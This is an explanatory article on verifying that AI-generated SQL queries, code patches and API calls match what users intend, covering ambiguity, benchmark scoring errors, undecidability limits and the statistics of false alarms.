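# Checking that AI-generated code, queries and API calls match what the user meant

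## Requests, formal actions and the ways they can differ

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can turn a sentence of ordinary language into a formal action, which is text with an exact meaning for a machine. A formal action may be a program, a database query, an operating system command or an API call, which is a structured message that makes other software do something, such as send a payment. A formal action can run without any error message and still do something the user did not want, because the computer executes only the text it receives.

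Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Software engineers have dealt with this problem for as long as programmers have written code for other people, but it is more pressing now that AI systems write and run actions that nobody reads. He argues that AI makes the problem worse in two ways. Models produce code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right and usually compiles, its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code.

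The *intent* is what the user wants. The *request* is what the user writes or says, which may express the intent incompletely or ambiguously. The *formal action* is the code, query or API call the model produces. A *specification* is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the action must achieve or avoid.

Lahiri shows what a specification adds with the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first program. A user who wanted the second could specify that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. These conditions are called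 postconditions because they must hold after the program has run, and a computer can test them automatically. A specification can also be as small as a single input with its expected output.

### A deletion request with two answers

Suppose that late in 2026 the manager of an online shop types: "Delete the accounts of customers who have not ordered since January." The shop's database has a table of accounts with a column called last_order, which holds the date of each customer's most recent order. For customers who have never ordered, the column holds NULL, the marker for a missing value in SQL, the standard language for databases. A model might write either of these queries:

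```sql
-- Query A
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE last_order < DATE '2026-01-01';

-- Query B
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE last_order < DATE '2026-01-01'
   OR last_order IS NULL;
```

Both run. On a table with four customers they have these effects:

| Customer | last_order | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 November 2025 | removes | removes |
| 2 | 20 January 2026 | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3 June 2026 | keeps | keeps |
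| 4 | NULL | keeps | removes |

Query A does not delete customer 4 because of how SQL treats missing values. NULL stands for an unknown value, so the comparison with January has no known result. PostgreSQL's *Comparison Functions and Operators*, a page in the manual of a widely used database system, explains that an ordinary comparison with NULL yields "unknown" rather than true or false. The row stays because a deletion removes only rows for which the condition is true, according to PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, the reference page for the command. Query B adds the test IS NULL, which always yields true or false. For customer 4, the whole condition becomes "unknown or true", which SQL evaluates as true.

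Negating the opposite condition does not help. A query with NOT (last_order >= DATE '2026-01-01') also fails to delete customer 4, because the negation of unknown is still unknown, even though the condition looks like a word-for-word rendering of "have not ordered since January". PostgreSQL gives no warning either. It returns the number of rows deleted, which would be 1 for query A and 2 for query B, and even a count of zero is not an error. Only a manager who already knew how many accounts should be deleted would notice a problem.

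The right query depends on what the manager intends. The literal wording favours query B, because a customer who has never ordered has not ordered since January. But a manager who wants to clear out lapsed customers may not want to remove someone who registered yesterday and is still choosing a first purchase.

The phrase "since January" is also ambiguous. If it includes January, the cutoff is 1 January, as in both queries above. If the manager means "after January", the cutoff is 1 February, and customer 2, who last ordered on 20 January, also loses the account. Two ambiguities with two readings each already allow four different queries for the same request.

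### Three gaps

The first gap is between the user's intent and the request. A request can be ambiguous, with wording that fits several intents, or it can omit something. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls a database request underspecified when the context allows several plausible interpretations that lead to different queries. Its example of an omission is "rank the products", which does not give the criterion or the direction. In an example of ambiguity from *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a question about how many issues were "opened" in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track problems, may or may not cover issues that somebody reopened that year. In the paper's tests of such questions, the model gpt-6-sol returned the intended result only 51% of the time.

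Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the database as well as the wording. Hu and colleagues note that "New York" can mean a city or a state, but causes no trouble in a database that has only a column for cities. A precise phrase, however, becomes ambiguous when several columns hold similar information. The same is true of the deletion request. If the shop created an account only when a customer placed a first order, no NULL could occur and queries A and B would always do the same thing.

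Researchers disagree about whether the data should count as well. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for database assistants, defines a question as ambiguous if it admits two or more valid queries that are not equivalent, so the deletion request is ambiguous whatever the table holds. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses a narrower test: two valid readings must give different results on the actual database. If every customer has ordered at least once, that test would not flag the choice between A and B. This is reasonable for a query that runs once but risky for one that the shop saves and runs every month, because A and B will give different results again as soon as a customer registers without buying anything.

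An action can also match the intent by luck. Li and colleagues tested an AI agent that could question a simulated user before writing a query. On one benchmark, requests contained an average of 3.6 ambiguities and the agent asked about 2.6 of them, yet it returned the correct result in 74.3% of cases. Some of those correct results depended on assumptions the agent never checked, so the same behaviour would have given the wrong answer to a user with a slightly different intent.

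The second gap, between request and specification, can cause errors even when the request is clear. Suppose the manager adds "including those who have never ordered". A person or a model translates the request into the postcondition "no remaining account has a last_order before 1 January 2026" and overlooks the addition. Query A satisfies this specification but not the request. Experts can miss such mistakes too. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

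The third gap, between specification and action, is the ordinary bug. A model may have a correct specification that covers customers without orders but then write "last_order = NULL" where it needed "last_order IS NULL". The query still runs, but the comparison yields unknown for every row, so the added condition never selects anything and the query behaves exactly like query A. The mistake is common enough that the PostgreSQL manual explicitly warns against it.

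Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, found a similar mistake in programs for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. To change a system setting called "key", the programs had to replace the line beginning "key=". Some searched for lines beginning "key" instead, so they could overwrite a different setting called "keys".

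In the deletion example, each gap can produce the same visible result, an account that should have been deleted but wasn't. The fix depends on the gap and may be to ask the manager a question, correct the specification or correct the query. Often nobody writes a specification, and the model goes straight from request to action. If the result is wrong, there is then no record of whether the model misread the request or understood it and made a mistake in the code.

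### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished validation from verification, usually in wording that goes back to a 1984 article by the American software engineer Barry Boehm. In the version in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, validation answers the question "am I building the right product?" and verification answers "am I building the product right?" Boehm also gave longer definitions, which appear in the UC Irvine lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010). In these, verification checks whether the output of one phase of development fulfils the requirements from the phase before, and validation evaluates the finished software against its requirements.

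By those longer definitions, both activities compare the software with something written down. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) distinguish them in a way that suits AI-generated actions better. They define verification as a check that two descriptions, such as a specification and a program, are consistent, and validation as a comparison of a description with people's actual needs, which "necessarily involves human judgment". Query A would pass verification completely if the specification leaves alone customers who have no orders. Deciding whether that specification was right is part of validation, and only the manager can do it.

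Mathematical proof has the same limit. *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988) reports computer scientist William Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, and that a proof can only show that one description of a product is equivalent to another. A proof that a product meets its specification shows that the product is correct only if the specification reflects exactly what the user expects.

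Councilman and colleagues put the same point in terms of sets. Let *U* be the set of all programs the user would be content with, usually a large set because there are many ways to do the same job. Let *S* be the set of programs that satisfy the specification. A program is correct if it belongs to *U*, but a checker can only test whether it belongs to *S*, because *U* exists only in the user's head. Requests leave details out, so Councilman and colleagues expect a good specification to be looser than the intent, with *U* inside a larger *S*. The remaining task is to show the user how a particular program fills in the details the request left out.

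The larger *S* can be very large. For example, query A and query B both satisfy the postcondition "no remaining account has a last_order before 1 January 2026", but so does a DELETE command with no condition, which empties the table.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an action that does not match the user's intent, and a *false rejection* when it blocks or flags one that does. If the manager wanted customers without orders removed, passing query A is a false acceptance, even if the check has correctly proved that query A meets its specification. False acceptances come from programs in *S* but not in *U*, and false rejections come from programs in *U* but not in *S*. A faulty checker can add further errors of both kinds.

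Pezzè and Young call a technique "optimistic" if it may accept faulty programs and "pessimistic" if it may reject good ones. Testing is the standard optimistic technique, because no finite number of tests covers every input. They judge a technique against the property it is supposed to verify, whereas false acceptance and false rejection are judged against the user's intent, which is a harder standard.

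Councilman and colleagues had six language models write 1,260 Ansible programs for 21 tasks. They determined which were correct, mainly by running them on test machines, and then gave them all to their own verifier, along with specifications they had written by hand.

| Programs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct | 277 | 57 |
| 926 incorrect | 70 | 856 |

The verifier falsely rejected 17% of the correct programs and falsely accepted 8% of the incorrect ones. Many of the false rejections had trivial causes, such as quotation marks around a value where the verifier expected none. Of the 70 false acceptances, 49 came from a single task with an ambiguous request to copy a file from one location to another. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but the models wrote programs that copied the file from the controlling computer, which the request also allowed. The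 verifier did list the assumptions behind these programs in its output, where a user could have objected to them.

The models in that experiment are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on tasks of this size. Suppose a generator gets 950 programs out of 1,000 right and the verifier's two error rates stay the same. The verifier would let about 4 of the 50 wrong programs through and stop about 162 of the 950 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its objections would be false alarms. The rates might well change, because the errors a better model still makes may be harder to detect, but the share of false alarms clearly tends to rise as generators improve. This matters wherever a person has to deal with the objections. Pezzè and Young note that people can pick real faults out of a report with a few spurious entries but cannot cope with a long list that consists mostly of false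 alarms.

Which of the two errors does more harm depends on the action. A false rejection of query B takes a minute of the manager's attention, but a false acceptance may destroy accounts that the shop can restore only from a backup, if it has one.

### Where the checks act

The main methods of checking intervene at different moments between the request and the execution of the action.

- Constrained decoding works during generation: at each step it blocks every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces next, that would break a given grammar or data format.
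- Equivalence checking works before execution and searches for an input, such as a table with a NULL in it, on which two candidate programs or queries behave differently.
- Specification extraction, also before execution, derives tests or postconditions from the request and checks the action against them.
- Back-translation describes the finished action in ordinary language before it runs, so that the user or a judge model, a language model that decides whether two texts mean the same, can compare the description with the request.
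- User confirmation works at approval, through a dialogue that asks the user to accept or refuse the action before it runs.
- Automatic action review gives that decision to an action classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action of an AI agent just before execution.

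## How often generated queries, code and API calls are wrong

Benchmarks measure how often models get formal actions wrong, using a fixed set of requests and a rule for marking the output. The error rate depends on the marking rule as well as the model. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 answered the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into SQL. By the benchmark's own rule, 45.8% of the answers were wrong. A judge model, GPT-5.4, marked 27.1% wrong, and a rebuilt, more lenient version of the same judge marked 17.4% wrong. All three figures are for the same run, although the judges left out some unclear cases.

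### Execution accuracy

BIRD scores generated queries by execution accuracy. For each question, a human annotator wrote a reference query. The scorer runs the generated query and the reference query on one test database and counts the question as correct if the results match. Two queries are equivalent only if their results match on every database the schema allows, so a match on one database doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

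Suppose the shop manager asks how many customers have not ordered since January, and wants to count people who have never ordered.

```sql
-- Reference answer
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM accounts
WHERE last_order < DATE '2026-01-01'
   OR last_order IS NULL;

-- Generated query
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM accounts
WHERE last_order < DATE '2026-01-01';
```

If every customer in the test database has ordered at least once, both queries return the same number and the scorer accepts the generated one, which is a false acceptance. On the shop's real table of four customers, the generated query returns 1, but the right answer is 2.

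A scorer can reject a correct query because of the form of its answer. If the manager asks which customers have not ordered, the reference query may return account numbers while the generated query returns names. Both identify the same people, but the cells differ, so the scorer marks the generated query wrong. Venkat and Anjali found that BIRD marked answers wrong for this reason, for giving 0.83 instead of 83%, and for returning both values when the question asked which was larger. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also lists differences in column order and column names as causes of false rejections.

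Wrong queries that pass a check are harder to count, because nobody looks at answers that pass. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, counted them while training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. The training rewarded the model whenever its query returned the same result as the reference query. The researchers then checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. It found one for an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries, and the share did not fall as training went on. In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because that customer had only ordered one item at a time.

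The one-third figure is better read as the share of accepted queries that are right only for certain data than as the share of all accepted queries that are wrong. The queries came from a model in training, and VeriEQL may build a database that could never occur in practice. Other tools, such as SpotIt, apply the same kind of search to benchmark scores.

### Current scores for database queries

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the highest published score on BIRD's hidden test set. Scores are higher on corrected questions. After Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6 on about 2,500 expert-checked examples, it correctly answered 93.8% of 498 corrected BIRD questions. Human experts scored 92.96% on BIRD's test set, though they answered different questions.

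Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. In May 2026, the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page showed a top score of 90.31 for the version that runs on the cloud database Snowflake. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 25.78 on the same version with Spider-Agent, a much simpler setup.

Accuracy drops when the data is messier. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies building data agents and wrote 104 questions that included the difficulties these companies described. Each question needs data from at least two databases. The same book may have the identifier bid_123 in one and bref_123 in the other, or a date may appear only inside a paragraph of text. The best of three agents, based on GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on a single try. The marking was lenient, since a response passed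 if it contained the right answer, even if it also contained wrong information.

| Benchmark | Tasks | System and date | Scoring rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development set | 1,534 | GPT-5.1, September 2026 | same result as reference | 54.2% |
| BIRD, development set | 1,515 | GPT-5.1, September 2026 | judge model | 72.9% |
| Spider 1.0, development set | 1,034 | GPT-5.1, October 2026 | same result as reference | 68.9% |
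| Spider 1.0, development set | 983 | GPT-5.1, October 2026 | judge model | 92.6% |
| BIRD, hidden test set | 1,789 | Agentar-Scale-SQL, best published as of 2026 | same result as reference | 81.67% |
| BIRD, corrected questions | 498 | Kimi-K2.6 with extra training, 2026 | same result as corrected reference | 93.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 547 | Native mini, May 2026 | same result as reference | 90.31% |
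| Data Agent Benchmark | 104 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | response contains the right answer | 57% |

Newer models than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are already in use, so today's error rates are probably lower.

### Errors in the reference answers

Execution accuracy also assumes that the reference answer is right. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI reviewer to flag suspicious examples, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

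These figures count an example as faulty if there is a mistake in the question, the hint that BIRD supplies with it, or the reference query. The most common cause, in 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks, was that the annotator had misunderstood the data or the structure of the database. Other annotators lacked knowledge of the subject. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses the enrolment figure for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. A Spider query passes latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order. Both queries run without an error message, so even paid specialists make the silent mistakes that the benchmarks are meant to detect in models.

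Other counts vary widely. An earlier audit of the same BIRD questions by the company Arcwise found errors in 32%. Zhu and Choi, from the same University of Illinois group as Jin, found at least one error in 61% of their sample of BIRD's training examples, and a wrong reference query in 52%. In Venkat and Anjali's study, GPT-5.4 judged only 10.5% of the reference answers wrong. That figure may be low partly because models miss errors. An AI reviewer that Zhu and Choi used caught only about a quarter of the errors their experts found. The experts were also strict. For example, they corrected a query that returned a single film with the most ratings because several films could tie for first place.

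Some questions have no single right answer. Jin and Zhu found ambiguous wording or an unclear output format in 78 of the 498 BIRD examples (16%) and 18 of the 121 Spider examples (15%). *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) gives the example "What ages do people have?" A reasonable query could list each age once, list one age per person or count the people of each age, and could include or leave out missing values. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, by the company Emergence AI, reports far more ambiguity, with 10 to 12 ambiguous points in an average question. It counts every choice that could change the result, such as the time zone of a date, whether or not a typical user would care.

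Correcting a benchmark's errors changes systems' scores, and changes their rankings even more. Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Systems moved five places on average, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, but a gain of 19 points is too large to be explained by the small sample. In 12 cases, they changed only the reference query and CHESS went from wrong to right. In 11 of these, its original query already matched the corrected reference.

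Some of Spider 2.0's databases are also live, so their data can change after the reference answers are created. Emergence AI examined 32 answers that did not match the benchmark's. In 20 cases, the data had changed since the reference was created. Five other mismatches came from differences between database systems, three from datasets that were no longer available, and only four from errors in the query. A top score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret. Spider's maintainers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu's audit, but a system can still lose points for a correct answer or gain them by reproducing a quirk of the reference. For instance, seven of the audited questions accepted only queries that removed quotation marks, a step not mentioned in the questions.

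### API calls

Benchmarks for API calls give a model a request and descriptions of the available functions, and the model must choose which functions to call and with what arguments. The best known is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) used 309 tasks from BFCL's fourth version and counted a task as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments. *PluginEval* (2026) has a similar all-or-nothing rule, so a model that makes three of four necessary calls gets no credit. This rule suits a user who needs the whole job done, but the resulting score doesn't show how close the model came.

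Benchmarks' official marks are often wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the marks on 496 tasks with the judgement of experts, who disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%). They disagreed with 20.0% of the marks on BFCL, 13.5% on MCP-Atlas, 30.5% on LiveMCPBench and 9.8% on the retail part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and uses a shop's software to change their orders. Fixed rules required exact matches where several values were acceptable, and judge models sometimes accepted success that the record did not support. Because experts disputed a fifth of the marks on BFCL, a lead of two or three points there is weak evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes.

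*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes a correct call that was marked wrong. The reference call for a phone app included the optional setting "dial_call: false", which the model left out. The strict comparison counted this as an error, although the phone would have done the same thing either way.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports error rates for three small models. On 200 BFCL requests that needed several calls, the models made the right number of calls but used a wrong function or, more often, a wrong argument value in 7% to 10% of cases. On 240 requests that none of the available functions suited, they called one anyway in 6 to 17 cases. One model responded to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling a function that searches for lawsuits. Large current models probably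 make fewer of these errors, but they can still make them.

### Code changes

The standard format for testing models on changes to existing software comes from SWE-bench. A model receives a problem report from a real open-source project, along with the project's code, and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the problem. The scorer accepts the patch if certain tests pass. These tests have the same role as the test database in execution accuracy and the same weakness, because a wrong patch passes if no test covers the case it gets wrong.

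Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested patches that three AI tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's other tests too, 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. They then generated new tests to look for inputs on which an accepted patch and the human fix behaved differently, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

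A difference in behaviour is not always an error, because a problem report often allows more than one fix. The researchers judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong, or about 8% of all accepted patches, but could not settle all the remaining cases. They estimated that the weak tests raised the tools' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points. Better models do not make the tests stricter, but the exact share may have changed because the tools are from 2024 and early 2025.

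### Errors that survive a successful run

Several of these studies also sorted the errors by kind. The shares in the table below have different bases and cannot be added up.

| Kind of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | averages each book's average rating instead of averaging all the ratings | 31% to 42% of wrong answers on the Data Agent Benchmark |
| Right plan, faulty code | a search for "MALE" also matches "FEMALE" | 44% to 57% of the same answers |
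| Wrong table or column | looks for a book's language in a column that does not hold it | 11% to 13% of the same answers |
| Missing condition | fails to exclude rows with missing values | 60% of the genuine model errors that remained in Zhu and Choi's tests |
| Wrong function or argument value | enters the wrong date | 7% to 10% of BFCL requests that needed several calls (small models) |
| Needless action | calls a function when none is suitable | 3% to 7% of BFCL requests with no suitable function (small models) |
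| Scope too wide | a patch changes behaviour that the human fix leaves alone | 27% of the patches that behaved differently from the human fix |

The first three rows come from Ma and colleagues, who had GPT-5 and then GPT-5.4 sort 196 failed attempts by type of error. Both models found that choosing the wrong data was the least common of the three errors, but they disagreed about the balance between bad plans and faulty code. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 attempts. Faulty code belongs to the gap between specification and action, where a good specification can expose it. But if the same model wrote both the plan and the specification, the specification may already contain the wrong plan.

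As models improve, ambiguity accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. Zhu and Choi inspected every remaining failure of their best model and classified 69% as valid readings of the question that differed from the annotator's. More skill at writing SQL would not fix those. The other 31% were real mistakes, and most involved conditions that the question did not mention but the database required, as with the customers with no orders in the shop's table.

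Most such errors leave few signs. An empty result is sometimes a sign. When GPT-5.1's final query returned no rows on BIRD, the answer was right at most 6.5% of the time in Venkat and Anjali's two runs, but on Spider 1.0, answers with an empty result were right 73% of the time. Asking the model again helps only a little. The researchers collected five answers to each BIRD question, and where at least four of them agreed, the answer was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% overall. In the remaining cases where the answers agreed, the model had made the same mistake repeatedly.

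### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark requests are clearer than real ones. BIRD gives the model a hint that explains terms and formulas, which an ordinary user would rarely write. Ma and colleagues reworded each question until their reviewers agreed on its meaning, and left out open-ended ones such as "why are my sales going down?" Automatic marking requires this preparation because each question needs a definite correct answer. Scores fall sharply when a model has to work out the intent in conversation. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026), GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one interactive setting and 17.00% in another. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may do much better, but its scores show how much easier the usual benchmark format makes the task.

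The query benchmarks also mostly test reading data rather than changing it. All the BIRD questions that Jin and Zhu audited and all 104 questions in the Data Agent Benchmark ask for read-only queries. A 10% error rate on such questions does not measure how often a model would delete the wrong accounts, or how much damage it would do. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as records of harmful actions by agents in live use.

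In live use, there is also no correct query written in advance to check the model's query against. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, point out that a company can therefore test a system before release and still not notice when its accuracy declines afterwards. They propose that a judge model list the conditions in the user's question and check whether the query contains all, some or none of them, or adds extra ones. This can catch a missing date range, but the judge has no access to the database. Arif and Singh instruct it to assume that every table and column named in the query exists, and it cannot check what they contain.

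Venkat and Anjali describe an illustrative error that a check for missing conditions would not catch. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and the query counts the rows whose location column names that state. It returns 2 instead of 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now records the state in the first part of each site's identifier.

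## What theory says a checker can and cannot establish

A better check would catch some of these errors, but others get through because of limits that apply to every check. Logic limits what a program can decide about another program or about a user's intent, and probability limits how much evidence a warning or a second opinion provides.

### No program can compare all programs

No check can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike, though that would be the ideal check. Given any program P and any input, one could write a second program that runs P on that input, discards the result and returns 0. This second program behaves exactly like one that simply returns 0 if P stops, and never returns if P runs forever. A check that could compare the second program with the one that simply returns 0 would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936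 that no program can decide this in every case. Such problems are called undecidable. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as satisfying a given specification.

An ordinary SQL query always finishes, so the argument for SQL relies instead on the unlimited number of possible databases. Any statement of first-order logic (the logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not") about the contents of tables can be written as an SQL query that returns a row if the statement is true of the database and nothing otherwise. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything exactly when no database makes the statement true. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether some database makes it true, so no program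 can decide equivalence for every pair of queries.

A program can still test two queries on larger and larger databases. If the queries differ, it will eventually find a database on which they return different results, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends.

Every checker must therefore be limited in some way, and one option is to restrict the language. *Qr-Hint* (2024), a paper on a system that suggests corrections to SQL queries, lists classes of queries for which programs can decide equivalence. The best known are conjunctive queries, which combine tables and keep the rows that meet every condition. Query B in the shop example is not conjunctive because it contains an OR.

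A checker can also limit the size of the inputs it checks, or return "unknown" in some cases. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of SQL tools. Tools that prove equivalence may fail to find a proof for equivalent queries, so a failure does not show that the queries differ. Tools that search for a database on which the queries differ can be trusted when they find one, but an unsuccessful search covers only databases up to a chosen size. Even with such a limit, *VeriEQL* (2024) settled only a little over 70% of 24,455 query pairs.

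Query equivalence is undecidable, so no method works for every pair of queries, but many pairs are easy to decide. For example, a single row with a NULL is enough to show that queries A and B are not equivalent.

### Intent has no automatic test

Even a perfect equivalence checker would need something correct to compare the action with. Suppose a check receives a request and a specification and decides whether the specification captures what the user meant. Two shop managers type the same deletion request, but one wants to remove customers who have never ordered and the other wants to keep them. Both times, the check receives the same request and the same specification, which says to remove them, so it must give the same answer. If it accepts, it is wrong about the second manager, and if it rejects, it is wrong about the first. This is true however the check works, so using a more capable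 model would not solve the problem.

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like this in BIRD. A question asks how many male patients with a certain disease had tests in a given period and did not stay in hospital. One query counts the patients and another counts their examinations. The researchers consider both defensible, because one user may want the number of people and another the hospital's workload.

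A check can still often be right by relying on what most users mean. If nine managers in ten want customers without orders removed, a check that always accepts that specification is right nine times in ten. No check can do better on this request using only the request and the specification. It would also need information about the particular user, such as earlier requests, the shop's written policy or the answer to a question.

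Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers to test against. Councilman and colleagues attribute this to the problem itself rather than to a design choice in their system.

A proof that code meets its specification does not establish that the specification matches what the user meant. *claimcheck* (2026) tested specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and every example its researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

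The limit matters only when people mean different things by the same words. Almost everyone who types "delete account 4127" wants the same result. How often ambiguity causes trouble has to be measured, and the estimates in the previous section ranged from about 15% of benchmark questions to nearly all of them.

### What questions can achieve

A checker can get the missing information by asking the user, and a few questions can be enough. Suppose a request has *k* equally likely readings. There are at most 2^*m* possible sequences of answers to *m* yes/no questions, so identifying the intended reading takes at least log₂ *k* questions, rounded up. Questions that halve the remaining readings each time reach this minimum. The deletion request has four readings, so two questions are enough, one for each ambiguity.

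The number of questions needed grows more slowly than the number of possible readings. A request with ten independent ambiguities, each with two options, has 1,024 readings, but ten questions are enough to identify the one the user meant. Many users would still not want to answer ten questions.

Multiple-choice questions further reduce how many questions a user must answer. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) measure a question's "disambiguation power" as the share of candidate programs that even the least helpful answer would eliminate. An evenly split yes/no question scores one half, and an evenly split question with four options scores three quarters. Narrowing 64 candidates to one would therefore take six such yes/no questions or three such four-option questions. In tests on tables, structured data and images, their system found the intended program every time,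 while earlier methods, which mostly asked users to label specific examples, failed on up to 36% of the tasks.

Readings are rarely equally likely. Suppose one of four readings has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. Asking about the likely one first, then the others one at a time, takes 1.5 questions on average instead of two. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) applies this idea to database queries by choosing the question that should remove the most uncertainty. *AskWise* (2026) also runs candidate queries to find questions that would separate readings with different results.

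These calculations assume that the user answers correctly. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. They also assume that the intended reading is on the list. If the model didn't generate it, the questions can only lead the user to a wrong reading.

### Why most warnings can be false

The Ansible verifier example showed that false alarms can outnumber correct warnings when most actions are right. The same kind of calculation gives an estimate of how far a user can trust the actions that pass. If 5% of 10,000 actions are wrong, a check that catches 90% of those 500 wrong actions flags 450 and lets 50 through. If it also flags 10% of the 9,500 correct actions, it raises 950 false alarms. Of the 1,400 flags, 450 (about 32%) are right. Of the 8,600 actions that pass, 50 (about 0.6%) are wrong.

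If a share *p* of actions is wrong, and the check flags a share *c* of the wrong actions and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies the same check to generators of different quality.

| Actions that are wrong | Flags that are right | Passed actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
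| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

When 5% of actions are wrong, the check greatly helps someone who relies on the actions that pass, because it reduces the error rate they face from one in 20 to one in 172. For half of its flags to be right, the check could flag at most 4.7% of the correct actions, or 0.9% if only 1% of all actions were wrong. The false rejection rate therefore has to fall roughly in proportion to the generator's error rate.

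A check also adds less accuracy as errors become rarer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example with 5% errors, accuracy rises from 95% to 99.4%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. With 1% errors, the gain is only 0.9 points, and the check still stops one correct action in ten.

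A system can spare people false alarms by discarding each flagged action and generating another until one passes. A false alarm then uses only some extra computing time. However, each retry is another chance for the checker to pass a wrong action. If the model misreads a request every time, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that a wrong action passes within ten attempts is 65%.

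### Checks that fail together

A second check adds little if it misses most of the errors that the first one missed. If each check misses 10% of wrong actions, the first alone lets through 50 of the 500 wrong actions in the example. If the two checks' misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, so 5 get through. But if the second misses 8 of every 10 errors that the first missed, together they miss 8%, so 40 get through.

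Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because the second check could miss 40 of the 50 errors that the first missed and only 10 of the 450 that the first caught, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. The second check also adds false alarms. If a flag from either check stops an action, and the false alarms are independent, the number of correct actions stopped rises from 950 to 1,805.

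Two checks are likely to miss some of the same errors even when they have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for any check to spot. Suppose nine in ten wrong actions are easy to catch, and each check misses 2% of these and 82% of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of all wrong actions, and 6.8% get past both, even if the checks' verdicts on any particular action are independent.

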